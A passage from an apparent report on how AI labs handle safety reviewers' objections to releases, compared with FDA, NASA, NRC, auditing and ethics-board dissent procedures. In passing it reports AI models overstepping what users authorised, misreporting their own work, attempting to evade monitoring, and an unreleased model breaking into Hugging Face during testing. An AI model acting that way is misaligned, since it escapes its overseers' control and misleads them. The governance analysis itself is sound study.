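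The dispute over a later model, GPT‑4 Turbo, came up in sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early funder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Altman's claim was incorrect. Asked whether she understood Altman to have been telling the truth, Murati answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, gave similar testimony and named the model as GPT‑4 Turbo.

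Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT‑4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert on nonprofit governance told Molo that a board of directors could not accept such conduct. But as Piedmont Exedra explained, that answer assumed Molo would prove his facts. The reported testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman misrepresented the legal advice, but it doesn't establish that the model reached the public without the joint board's approval.

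There are also reasons to treat the witnesses with some caution. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and McCauley was a director when the board dismissed Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that Murati's exhibits mostly make her own story more confusing. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Since the lawsuit was about OpenAI's turn to profit, the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. The coverage is less clear about how OpenAI answers that allegation.

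It matters who grants an exemption from review. According to Murati, the chief executive told her that the lawyers had granted the exemption. She found out that the general counsel's version was different only because she asked for it herself.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑4.1 without publishing a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company may still have reviewed the model internally, but because of this classification, outsiders had no safety report to read.

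### GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.1 Astra: one released, one held

OpenAI began releasing GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after it announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have halted the launch but evidently did not. OpenAI does not appear to have published a vote, a dissent or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so we can't tell whether the committee debated the release at length or simply raised no objection.

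OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed evidence for judging the case for release, but it does not identify anyone who was unconvinced. It covers the model's internal deployment, whether it obeyed restrictions and its attempts to evade monitoring, and it includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Some cybersecurity customers received access first, and other paying customers were to follow, but OpenAI excluded users on the free and cheapest plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A reviewer might have refused an unrestricted launch and the sponsor might have accepted a smaller one, or the sponsor might equally have proposed these limits from the start.

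Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate among OpenAI's staff, in the week after the launch, about the broader question of how far and how fast the race could safely go. According to a letter by three former staff, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing the frontier". An employee could sign it and still think that Astra was safe to release.

Later in September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra. The model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report accurately on its own work. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off in which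 a model that pushes harder to finish a task is also more likely to overstep.

Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI has not said who made it. A reviewer may have objected and won, or the sponsor may have seen the test results and withdrawn the model before anyone had to object. The second would also be a good outcome, but we would learn nothing from it about how OpenAI handles disagreements.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT‑4o update, since the company held back a model because of how it behaved. But it applied only to external deployment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said OpenAI sets an especially high bar for models it ships to users, and the company did not say whether it would keep testing GPT‑6.1 Astra internally. The hold also appears to have lasted. Between 7 October and 9 November, the company's *Safety*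 page listed a system card for a related model, GPT‑6.1 Terra, but no post about GPT‑6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's preparedness team and three dismissals

Two other disputes at OpenAI in 2026 were about the people who assess models, not about a particular release. They are relevant because a company can change the results of future reviews by changing who does them.

The first disagreement is over a report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. The Financial Times dated the change to the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, as Constantin noted in an update to her article. OpenAI added that these specialists all report to Jain. The disagreement is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin was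 concerned that no single team now has the whole picture.

When an earlier head of preparedness left the role in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance. His predecessor, Aleksander Madry, had held the role until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. The company said he would continue to work on safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness.

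It isn't public who ordered the 2026 change or whether the team's members opposed it. The change may lead specialists who disagree about a model to settle the matter with their shared manager before the Safety Advisory Group hears of it.

The second dispute began when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

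Each gave a separate account of what had happened:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation, during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that the company told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
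- Balesni said the company told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property and wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter explains that the IT department failed to remove this access when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

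OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement. OpenAI did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, so an outsider can't judge which side is right.

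The reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. It isn't public whether any of the three bodies that received the letter looked into the dismissals themselves.

None of the three researchers claims to have lost their job for objecting to a release, so the connection to release decisions is indirect. If the remaining staff believe the letter, they may be more reluctant to object to the next model, even if OpenAI's version turns out to be true. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from outside assessment. OpenAI has not abandoned outside assessment, since it signed agreements with four evaluators in November.

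### How the cases compare

The table sorts the release decisions by what happened to the objection. The last two rows cover decisions with no publicly known objection.

| Route | Case | Who decided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection overruled | GPT‑4o update | OpenAI, no individual named | The company's own account |
| Objection rewritten (disputed) | Bard | Senior leaders in product, research and business | Anonymous sources and the director's statements |
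| Review not triggered | GPT‑4 test in India | Apparently Microsoft | Insiders' accounts |
| Review not triggered (alleged) | GPT‑4 Turbo | Disputed | Sworn testimony about what Altman said |
| Held back, possibly after an objection | GPT‑6.1 Astra | Not public | The company's statement |
| Released, no known objection | GPT‑6 Astra | OpenAI; its board committee did not stop the launch | The company's announcements and system card |

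An overruled objection is easier to learn from than one that was rewritten or a review that nobody requested. OpenAI could look back at its testers' comments on GPT‑4o, see that they had noticed a real problem, and change its rules. When an objection has been rewritten, a later investigator may find only the edited version, and when nobody asked the reviewers, there is no assessment to find.

These failures also have different causes. The reviewers of Bard and the testers of GPT‑4o apparently could only advise, so the companies could proceed without breaking a rule. A veto would have helped if the reviewers themselves had held it, rather than their director. The joint safety board reportedly could approve or refuse a release, and the dispute is about whether its approval was needed or sought. A stronger veto would not help such a board if the company never submits the model.

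Clear examples of an objection succeeding are rare. Google decided in 2020 that Meena, an earlier chatbot, was too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the New York Times. The joint safety board's refusal to approve two of the three GPT‑4 enhancements may be another, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI then dropped them.

No public case closely matches the example of a sponsor, a safety reviewer with a veto and a chief executive who settles their disagreement. Bard comes closest, because a director escalated the assessment to senior leaders, who approved the launch. But those leaders decided as a group, and the reviewers had no veto. The argument that escalation can turn a two-party review into one person's decision therefore rests more on logic and written rules than on recorded cases.

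### Why public cases are a biased sample

These cases don't show that companies usually overrule their reviewers. Reviewers who persuade their company to delay a model have little reason to call a journalist, while those who lose may feel they have no other way to be heard.

Public cases can overstate how often companies overrule objections if people speak out more often about overruled objections than upheld ones. Suppose reviewers at a company make 100 objections, of which it upholds 70 and overrules 30. If one in ten of the overruled objections becomes public but only one in a hundred of the upheld ones, we would expect to hear of 3 overruled objections and 0.7 upheld ones. About four in five public cases would then involve overruled objections, although the company overruled only 30% of all objections.

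Lawsuits also affect which cases become public. The testimony about GPT‑4 Turbo emerged because Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that they attacked his credibility in cross-examination. The lawyers had no reason to ask witnesses about models that went through the safety board without trouble.

The public record probably also makes reviewers look more accurate than they are. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about GPT‑4o because the update failed publicly. If the model had behaved well, the company would have had little reason to mention those doubts. Mistaken decisions to hold back a model are even harder to spot, since nobody outside the company can find out that an unreleased model was safe.

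Other biases make companies look better. An employee who decides not to object leaves nothing to report, and if a model skips review, the people who would have objected may not know it exists. Companies also choose which holds to announce and how to describe them, although the Wall Street Journal reported the GPT‑6.1 Astra decision first.

The cases here also come from only three companies: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most involve OpenAI, partly because a lawsuit and intense press coverage exposed much of its internal business. No comparable dispute at Anthropic appears to be public. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may never have disagreed about a model, or may have settled every disagreement in private.

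To estimate how often objections succeed, an outsider would need to know how many models each company reviewed, how many drew an objection and what happened to those that did. No company discussed here appears to publish that information.

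## How do other high-stakes fields settle a reviewer's objection?

Older fields differ on whether a reviewer's objection can be overruled. In American research ethics and auditing, the objection is binding, and no senior colleague can approve the work over it. At the US drug and nuclear regulators, a senior official can overrule the objector. At NASA, certain specialists can stop a project's managers from going ahead, but the managers can escalate the dispute.

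| Field | Who objects | Effect of the objection | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics | Ethics board | Stops the study | Nobody at the institution |
| Auditing | Second partner | Stops the audit report | Nobody at the firm |
| Drug approval | The regulator's review team | Advice only | A senior official |
| Spaceflight | Technical authority | Binds the project's managers unless they escalate | Higher officials, up to the head of NASA |
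| Nuclear regulation | Staff who worked on a document | Usually delays the document until managers respond | A more senior manager |

Universities, audit firms and NASA review their own work, as an AI company does. The drug and nuclear regulators mostly judge other organisations' products, so the officials who settle a dispute don't profit from an approval.

### Research ethics: officials can only say no

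Most federally funded studies on people in the United States need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants. Under 45 CFR 46.112, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, the institution's officials may reject a study that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve a study without IRB approval. The same rule applies to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, according to eCFR's *Review by institution*.

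This is a one-way override, which lets through fewer unsafe projects than a single review but blocks more safe ones. Animal research has a similar rule. In 2009 the president of Oklahoma State University cancelled an anthrax study on baboons that the university's animal-care committee had approved. He could not have approved the study if the committee had rejected it.

The rule accepts approval from any IRB, so a researcher whose trial is rejected can shop for approval. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, submitted a fake trial of a fictitious surgical gel to several boards. Two rejected it, but another approved it. A sponsor could likewise take a refused AI model to one reviewer after another.

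An AI company that adopted this rule could close the gap by naming the reviewer in advance.

OpenAI couldn't give its rule the same legal force as the federal rule on institutional review boards (IRBs). A university that breaks the federal rule can lose its research funding, and its president can't rewrite the rule, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can change its policy unless the company's board intervenes. An IRB can also require researchers to explain the risks to participants and get their consent, but many of the people an unsafe AI model could harm would never have agreed to use it.

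### Auditing: a second partner must agree

Public companies hire an audit firm to check their accounts and report on whether investors can rely on them. One partner at the firm leads the audit. *AS 1220*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires a second reviewer to examine the work and approve the report before the firm issues it. When the standard took effect, PCAOB explained that it was following the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that calls for "concurring or second partner review".

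Of the five fields, auditing is the closest match to two-party review. The second reviewer may approve only if, after a careful review, they know of no significant deficiency, such as too little evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. The standard gives the lead partner no way to issue the report without that approval.

Second reviewers still miss many problems. The regulator's inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. In 46% of those they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, they concluded that the firm had issued its report without enough evidence for its opinion. Each of those reports should already have had a second reviewer's approval.

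These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, since inspectors choose some audits because they are riskier. They also don't measure how often a reviewer passes a defective audit. To calculate that, we would need to know how many defective audits the second reviewers caught and sent back, which firms don't publish.

PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review* found that, after the standard took effect, second reviewers became involved earlier and firms reconsidered how they assigned these reviewers. Audit quality also improved somewhat, but the regulator cautioned that its evidence could not establish the cause.

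The second reviewer misses problems partly because they mainly read the team's documents and question its members instead of repeating the tests. A problem the team overlooked may not appear in the file. AI reviewers who work from a summary of the sponsor's tests have the same difficulty. The firm also chooses the second reviewer, who is often a partner who shares in its profits and so has an interest in keeping the client.

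An AI company could copy the requirement for a second signature and the list of deficiencies that oblige the reviewer to withhold it. The reviewer's personal stake would be harder to reproduce. The audit regulator can fine a careless second reviewer or bar them from the work, so a reviewer under pressure can reply that signing would put their career at risk. AI safety reviewers have no licence to lose, and no professional body supports them if they refuse.

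### Drug approval: overruled in writing

At the FDA, a team of specialists reviews each new drug and makes a recommendation that a more senior official can reject. The officials record their reasons, and the agency has released many of these records, so outsiders can follow some of its disputes closely.

One of the best documented cases concerns eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Their bodies make little or none of the protein dystrophin. The drug's manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, tested it in a trial of 12 boys, and the final analysis left out two of them, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA’s Criticism Uncovered*.

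Sarepta could seek accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, in this case an increase in dystrophin. FDA officials presented the application to an outside advisory committee in April 2016 (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016, *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee*). The professional society RAPS (2016) reported that the clinical team leader, Ronald Farkas, doubted that the drug "unequivocally" produced dystrophin at all. The committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not meet the standard for accelerated approval.

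Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. Ellis Unger, a director in the centre whose office had reviewed the drug, appealed her decision on 18 July in the 27-page *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016). According to RAPS, he wrote that the neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology reviewers, his own office and the Office of New Drugs all thought Sarepta had not shown that the drug worked at the dose it studied.

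Unlike the sponsors' appeals considered earlier, this one came from a reviewer challenging an approval, so it could have prevented a wrongful release.

The case went to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. On 8 August, the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, sent him the memo *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, she raised the possibility that Sarepta's finances had influenced Woodcock, who had warned that the company would run short of money without the approval.

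Califf let Unger and Borio comment on a draft of his decision, and both criticised it. Unger disputed the claim that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reported that Borio thought the draft played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. In one study, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the healthy level to 0.44%.

Califf concluded that Woodcock had not given in to pressure, and he let her decision stand. He did so partly because he did not want a political appointee to interfere in drug approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath*. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016 (Pink Sheet, *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*) and required Sarepta to run another trial.

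Califf had a good reason for deferring, but doing so weakened the appeal. If the final arbiter prefers not to substitute their own view of the science for that of the official below them, that official has the last word in practice. The written record let outsiders see the objections and judge the reasoning, but it did not change the result.

The FDA overruled its reviewers again over Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who headed the centre responsible for gene therapies, granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk. The reviewers had opposed approval, but an advisory committee had supported it by 8 votes to 6. A trial of 125 boys then missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers a second time and extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

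In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying it to such patients in June and briefly paused all US shipments in July at the FDA's request. In November the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning. The reviewers had mainly objected that Sarepta hadn't shown the treatment worked, so the deaths don't prove they foresaw this danger. But patients and doctors accept a serious risk because they expect a benefit, and the reviewers had questioned whether there was one.

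AI companies could publish a written record of reviewers' objections. In the eteplirsen case, outsiders could read the objection, the reply and the objector's comments on the reply. After OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Astra, they couldn't tell whether any reviewer had objected. A company might need to remove details that would help an attacker, but it could still publish who objected, on what grounds and why the arbiter disagreed.

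The FDA's overrides are a weaker argument for letting a chief executive overrule a safety reviewer. Woodcock and Marks worked for the regulator, not for Sarepta, whereas a chief executive would be deciding on their own company's product.

### Spaceflight: an objection that disappeared on the way up

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the unusually cold weather forecast would stop the rubber rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the seals had flown.

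NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The senior managers then agreed to recommend a launch, although their engineers still opposed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition, so they did not knowingly overrule the objection. The senior leaders who approved Bard may have been in a similar position if they saw only the edited assessment.

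NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers wanted images to check for damage, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

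NASA created three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* link them to the board's recommendation. According to NASA (2013), its protection of dissenting opinions also came from that recommendation.

According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, from an earlier edition of the rules, a technical authority's direction about its own requirements binds a project's managers. Managers who disagree can accept the direction or ask for a review by more senior people on both the technical and the management side. The objection therefore stands unless the managers escalate it, and the technical side is represented at each level of review.

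Other staff can object too. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* lets them agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a dissent. The second option lets someone register a doubt without starting a formal dispute. NASA renamed the procedure "formal dissent" in August 2020, according to the change log in *NPD 1000.0C* (2023).

At NASA, a formal dissent is for a disagreement that someone considers important enough to need a prompt decision from higher management. Technical authorities guide the dissent through the process, and it can go as far as the Administrator, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). The two sides write down the facts they agree on, and each adds its own position and recommendation. An engineer in the same position as Thiokol's engineers could therefore take the objection to the person who makes the final decision.

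NASA's procedure can still leave the final decision to one person, as it did in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on its fuel tank might break off, but the Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, although one successful flight can't show whether the risk was worth taking.

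A company could easily adopt two parts of this system: the objection stands while managers escalate it, and the final decider hears from the objector. It could also make an override less dangerous by first arranging a fallback, such as a way to withdraw a hosted model quickly.

NASA's engineers could also compare a planned launch with measurements from earlier flights, and the coldest previous flight gave them a specific limit to defend. AI reviewers often lack this advantage. If a new model has abilities that no earlier model had, they may not be able to name a comparable limit.

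### Nuclear regulation: the objector gets time and an answer

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagree with its technical judgments can file a non-concurrence against a draft document, or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted.

Under the non-concurrence directive, NRC (2020), anyone who wrote, contributed to or was asked to review a draft can object to it. They normally discuss the problem informally first, then submit a form with their reasons and any proposed alternatives. An approver, usually the senior manager above the document's signer, oversees the response. Everyone else who has to agree to the document receives the objection and the response, and can withdraw their agreement.

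The signer normally has to wait until the approver approves the response. In rare cases the signer can go ahead sooner, after coordinating with the director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement. Managers must not hold objectors responsible for the delay. An objection therefore holds the document only temporarily. The objector can demand a written answer, but the agency can issue the document even if the answer doesn't persuade the objector.

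Some reviewers who object want much less than a reversal. In a 2013 case, staff wanted to add three paragraphs of clarification to an assessment of a planned reactor, according to a form released by the NRC. Senior staff also use the procedure. In a more recent case, Bhatt, Nolan and Patton, two senior engineers and a branch chief, jointly filed a non-concurrence and asked for a written evaluation.

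A differing professional opinion gets a more independent review. Under NRC (2023), a panel of normally three people studies it, including one from a list that the objector may supply. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be the objector's direct supervisor. The panel only advises, and the head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. An objector who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, for some offices, to the Commission itself.

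Staff seldom use the procedure. According to NRC (2014), they filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014. The agency decided 24 of these, and staff withdrew one. In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they were unwilling to use the procedure. The NRC did not report how many of the 24 objectors persuaded the agency to change its position.

The NRC inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found that non-concurrence was valuable and generally worked as intended. Not everyone trusted the process. Utility Dive reported that a former manager of both procedures wrote an internal study in 2018 on reprisals against staff who raised concerns, and that the study drew on surveys of people who had used the differing-opinion procedure. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) argued that the study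 showed staff were afraid to speak up. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's procedures for handling objections. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly thought the procedures took too much effort. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but couldn't be used to test the other concerns.

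Harrison also compared the NRC with NASA, the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, none of which measured how well its dissent procedures worked except through staff surveys. So even agencies with long-established procedures couldn't say how often an objector turned out to be right. Harrison warned against using the number of objections as a substitute measure, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

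The NRC has since tried to make the procedures much faster. In October 2025, *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, recommended matching the response to the safety importance of the issue. Congress had already asked for something similar, and in March 2026 the agency announced new targets, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

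| Procedure | Before (business days) | New target (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59, the historical time | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135, a target often missed | 11–21 |

The agency now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and frees the assigned staff from other work until they finish. It tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average.

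Two trials are too few to show that a faster review is as careful, and neither involved a differing professional opinion. Under the 2023 rules, the panel had 75 business days just to write its report. The new ranking also gives whoever applies it some influence over the outcome, because an objection they rate as minor will get less attention. The 2023 directive had warned against a "schedule-driven process" that overlooked how serious or complex an issue was.

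An AI company could use this kind of temporary hold for decisions where a permanent veto would go too far, such as a routine update to a hosted model. It could also easily copy the practice of sending the objection to everyone who has already approved the release, which might bring out doubts that others had kept to themselves. However, employees of a private company usually have less protection than the NRC's staff, who work for a public agency whose inspector general can investigate retaliation.

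### Standards of evidence and time

In some of these fields, reviewers can test their objections against an agreed standard. Auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules. FDA officials disagreed strongly about eteplirsen, but all were trying to answer the same legal question, whether the increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

AI reviewers have no equally settled test for whether a model is safe enough, so a company can't easily tell a justified refusal from an overcautious one, and its chief executive would have trouble showing that an override was reasonable. To copy the audit rule, a company would first have to write its own list of deficiencies that require a refusal.

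AI companies also work much faster. The NRC's old target was 135 business days, or about 27 weeks. Even the eteplirsen dispute, which had a commissioner's attention, lasted nine weeks from Unger's appeal to the approval. OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Astra and held back its successor within a month.

If an AI company took six months to resolve each objection, a disputed model could be out of date before anyone decided whether to release it. Sponsors would then have a strong reason to avoid the procedure, and reviewers might hesitate to start it except over the most serious dangers. The NRC's new targets of two to four weeks would suit AI releases better, if the company gave its reviewers enough time and staff to examine the evidence.

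## What keeps each reviewer's judgment independent?

A reviewer's judgment is independent if the people who gain from a release can't threaten the reviewer's job, choose the evidence or cut the work short. The reviewer must also form an opinion before hearing anyone else's. The best evidence is about who appoints and pays the reviewer. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. Outside reviewers of AI companies have gained much better access since September 2026, but no published agreement lets them stop a release.

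### Who appoints, pays and removes the reviewer?

Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must have their pollution audited by private firms, which the plants normally choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half the plants, they assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a pollution limit when it did not. The plants they audited then reduced their emissions.

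The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to check than a judgment that an AI model is safe. Still, the auditors had the same training and instruments under both systems, so the false reports came largely from their incentives.

An AI company could copy much of this. Its board could appoint the safety reviewer, set the reviewer's pay and budget, and be the only body able to dismiss them, giving its reasons in writing. Pay in company shares is a particular problem because a successful launch may make the reviewer richer. The company could pay its reviewers in cash, or at least not tie their bonuses to launches.

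A reviewer's independence also depends on the length of the appointment. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms that the company's leadership can renew, so leadership can remove a persistent critic by not renewing their term. A single longer, non-renewable term would remove that threat, but the company would have to keep a poor reviewer for longer unless the board could dismiss them for neglecting the work. A reviewer who hopes to join the sponsor's team next year also has a reason to please it, and a waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that incentive.

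### Does the reviewer control the evidence?

A reviewer with a secure job can still be misled if the file they receive leaves out relevant evidence. METR's early reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments relied heavily on what the company supplied. In a pilot, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also had its own measurements of the length of tasks that Claude models could complete, but it hadn't collected them for the review.

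METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the report's public version. That material is enough to find a weak argument but less useful for finding a danger that the company never tested for. GovAI similarly noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

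Reviewers can judge more independently if they can commission tests. This requires access to the model, computing power and a budget they can spend without the sponsor's permission. They also need some control over the scope, since the first test may reveal a problem elsewhere. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with METR gives METR part of this control. METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey.

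Reviewers also need to see the model well before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before launch could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because they arose earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while only the company's own staff are using the model, and these risks depend partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during a test was unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late.

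### Why write opinions down before discussion?

People tend to adjust too little from the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents to visit a house and value it. The agents received the same information except for the asking price. Those who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $129,000. Yet few agents listed the asking price among their main considerations.

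The groups were small, and an asking price can carry real information about a house. A sponsor's risk estimate can be informative too, but the sponsor also wants a particular answer. A reviewer who reads "we judge the risk to be low" before the test results may therefore end up closer to that view than the results justify.

Reviewers can influence each other in the same way. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row. Some saw other people's answers between rounds. These students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident.

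This doesn't mean that reviewers should never talk. In the voting experiments by Goeree and Yariv, discussion improved decisions because each person had separate information to share. Reviewers can keep that benefit if they write down their own opinions first:

1. Each reviewer receives the evidence without the sponsor's recommendation.
2. Each writes down a decision, an estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe, and the main reasons.
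3. Someone with no stake in the release, such as the board's secretary, collects the opinions and opens them together.
4. The reviewers discuss the evidence and may change their minds, but their original opinions stay on file, with the reasons for any change.

Having reviewers file sealed opinions takes little extra time and makes it harder for someone to alter an objection later. If the two reviewers of Google's Bard had done this, senior leaders could have compared the sealed opinions with the version that the reviewers' director edited.

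The staff who look for weaknesses in Anthropic's draft Risk Reports know the drafters' conclusion from the start. Anthropic could ask a few of them to estimate the risk themselves before they read the draft.

### Who decides that a review is needed?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. Any one of four parties can trigger the redaction condition, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. If it decides the model isn't, the policy doesn't require a full outside review.

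A model can meet that definition if AI progress has doubled in speed and research automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR studied this question at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

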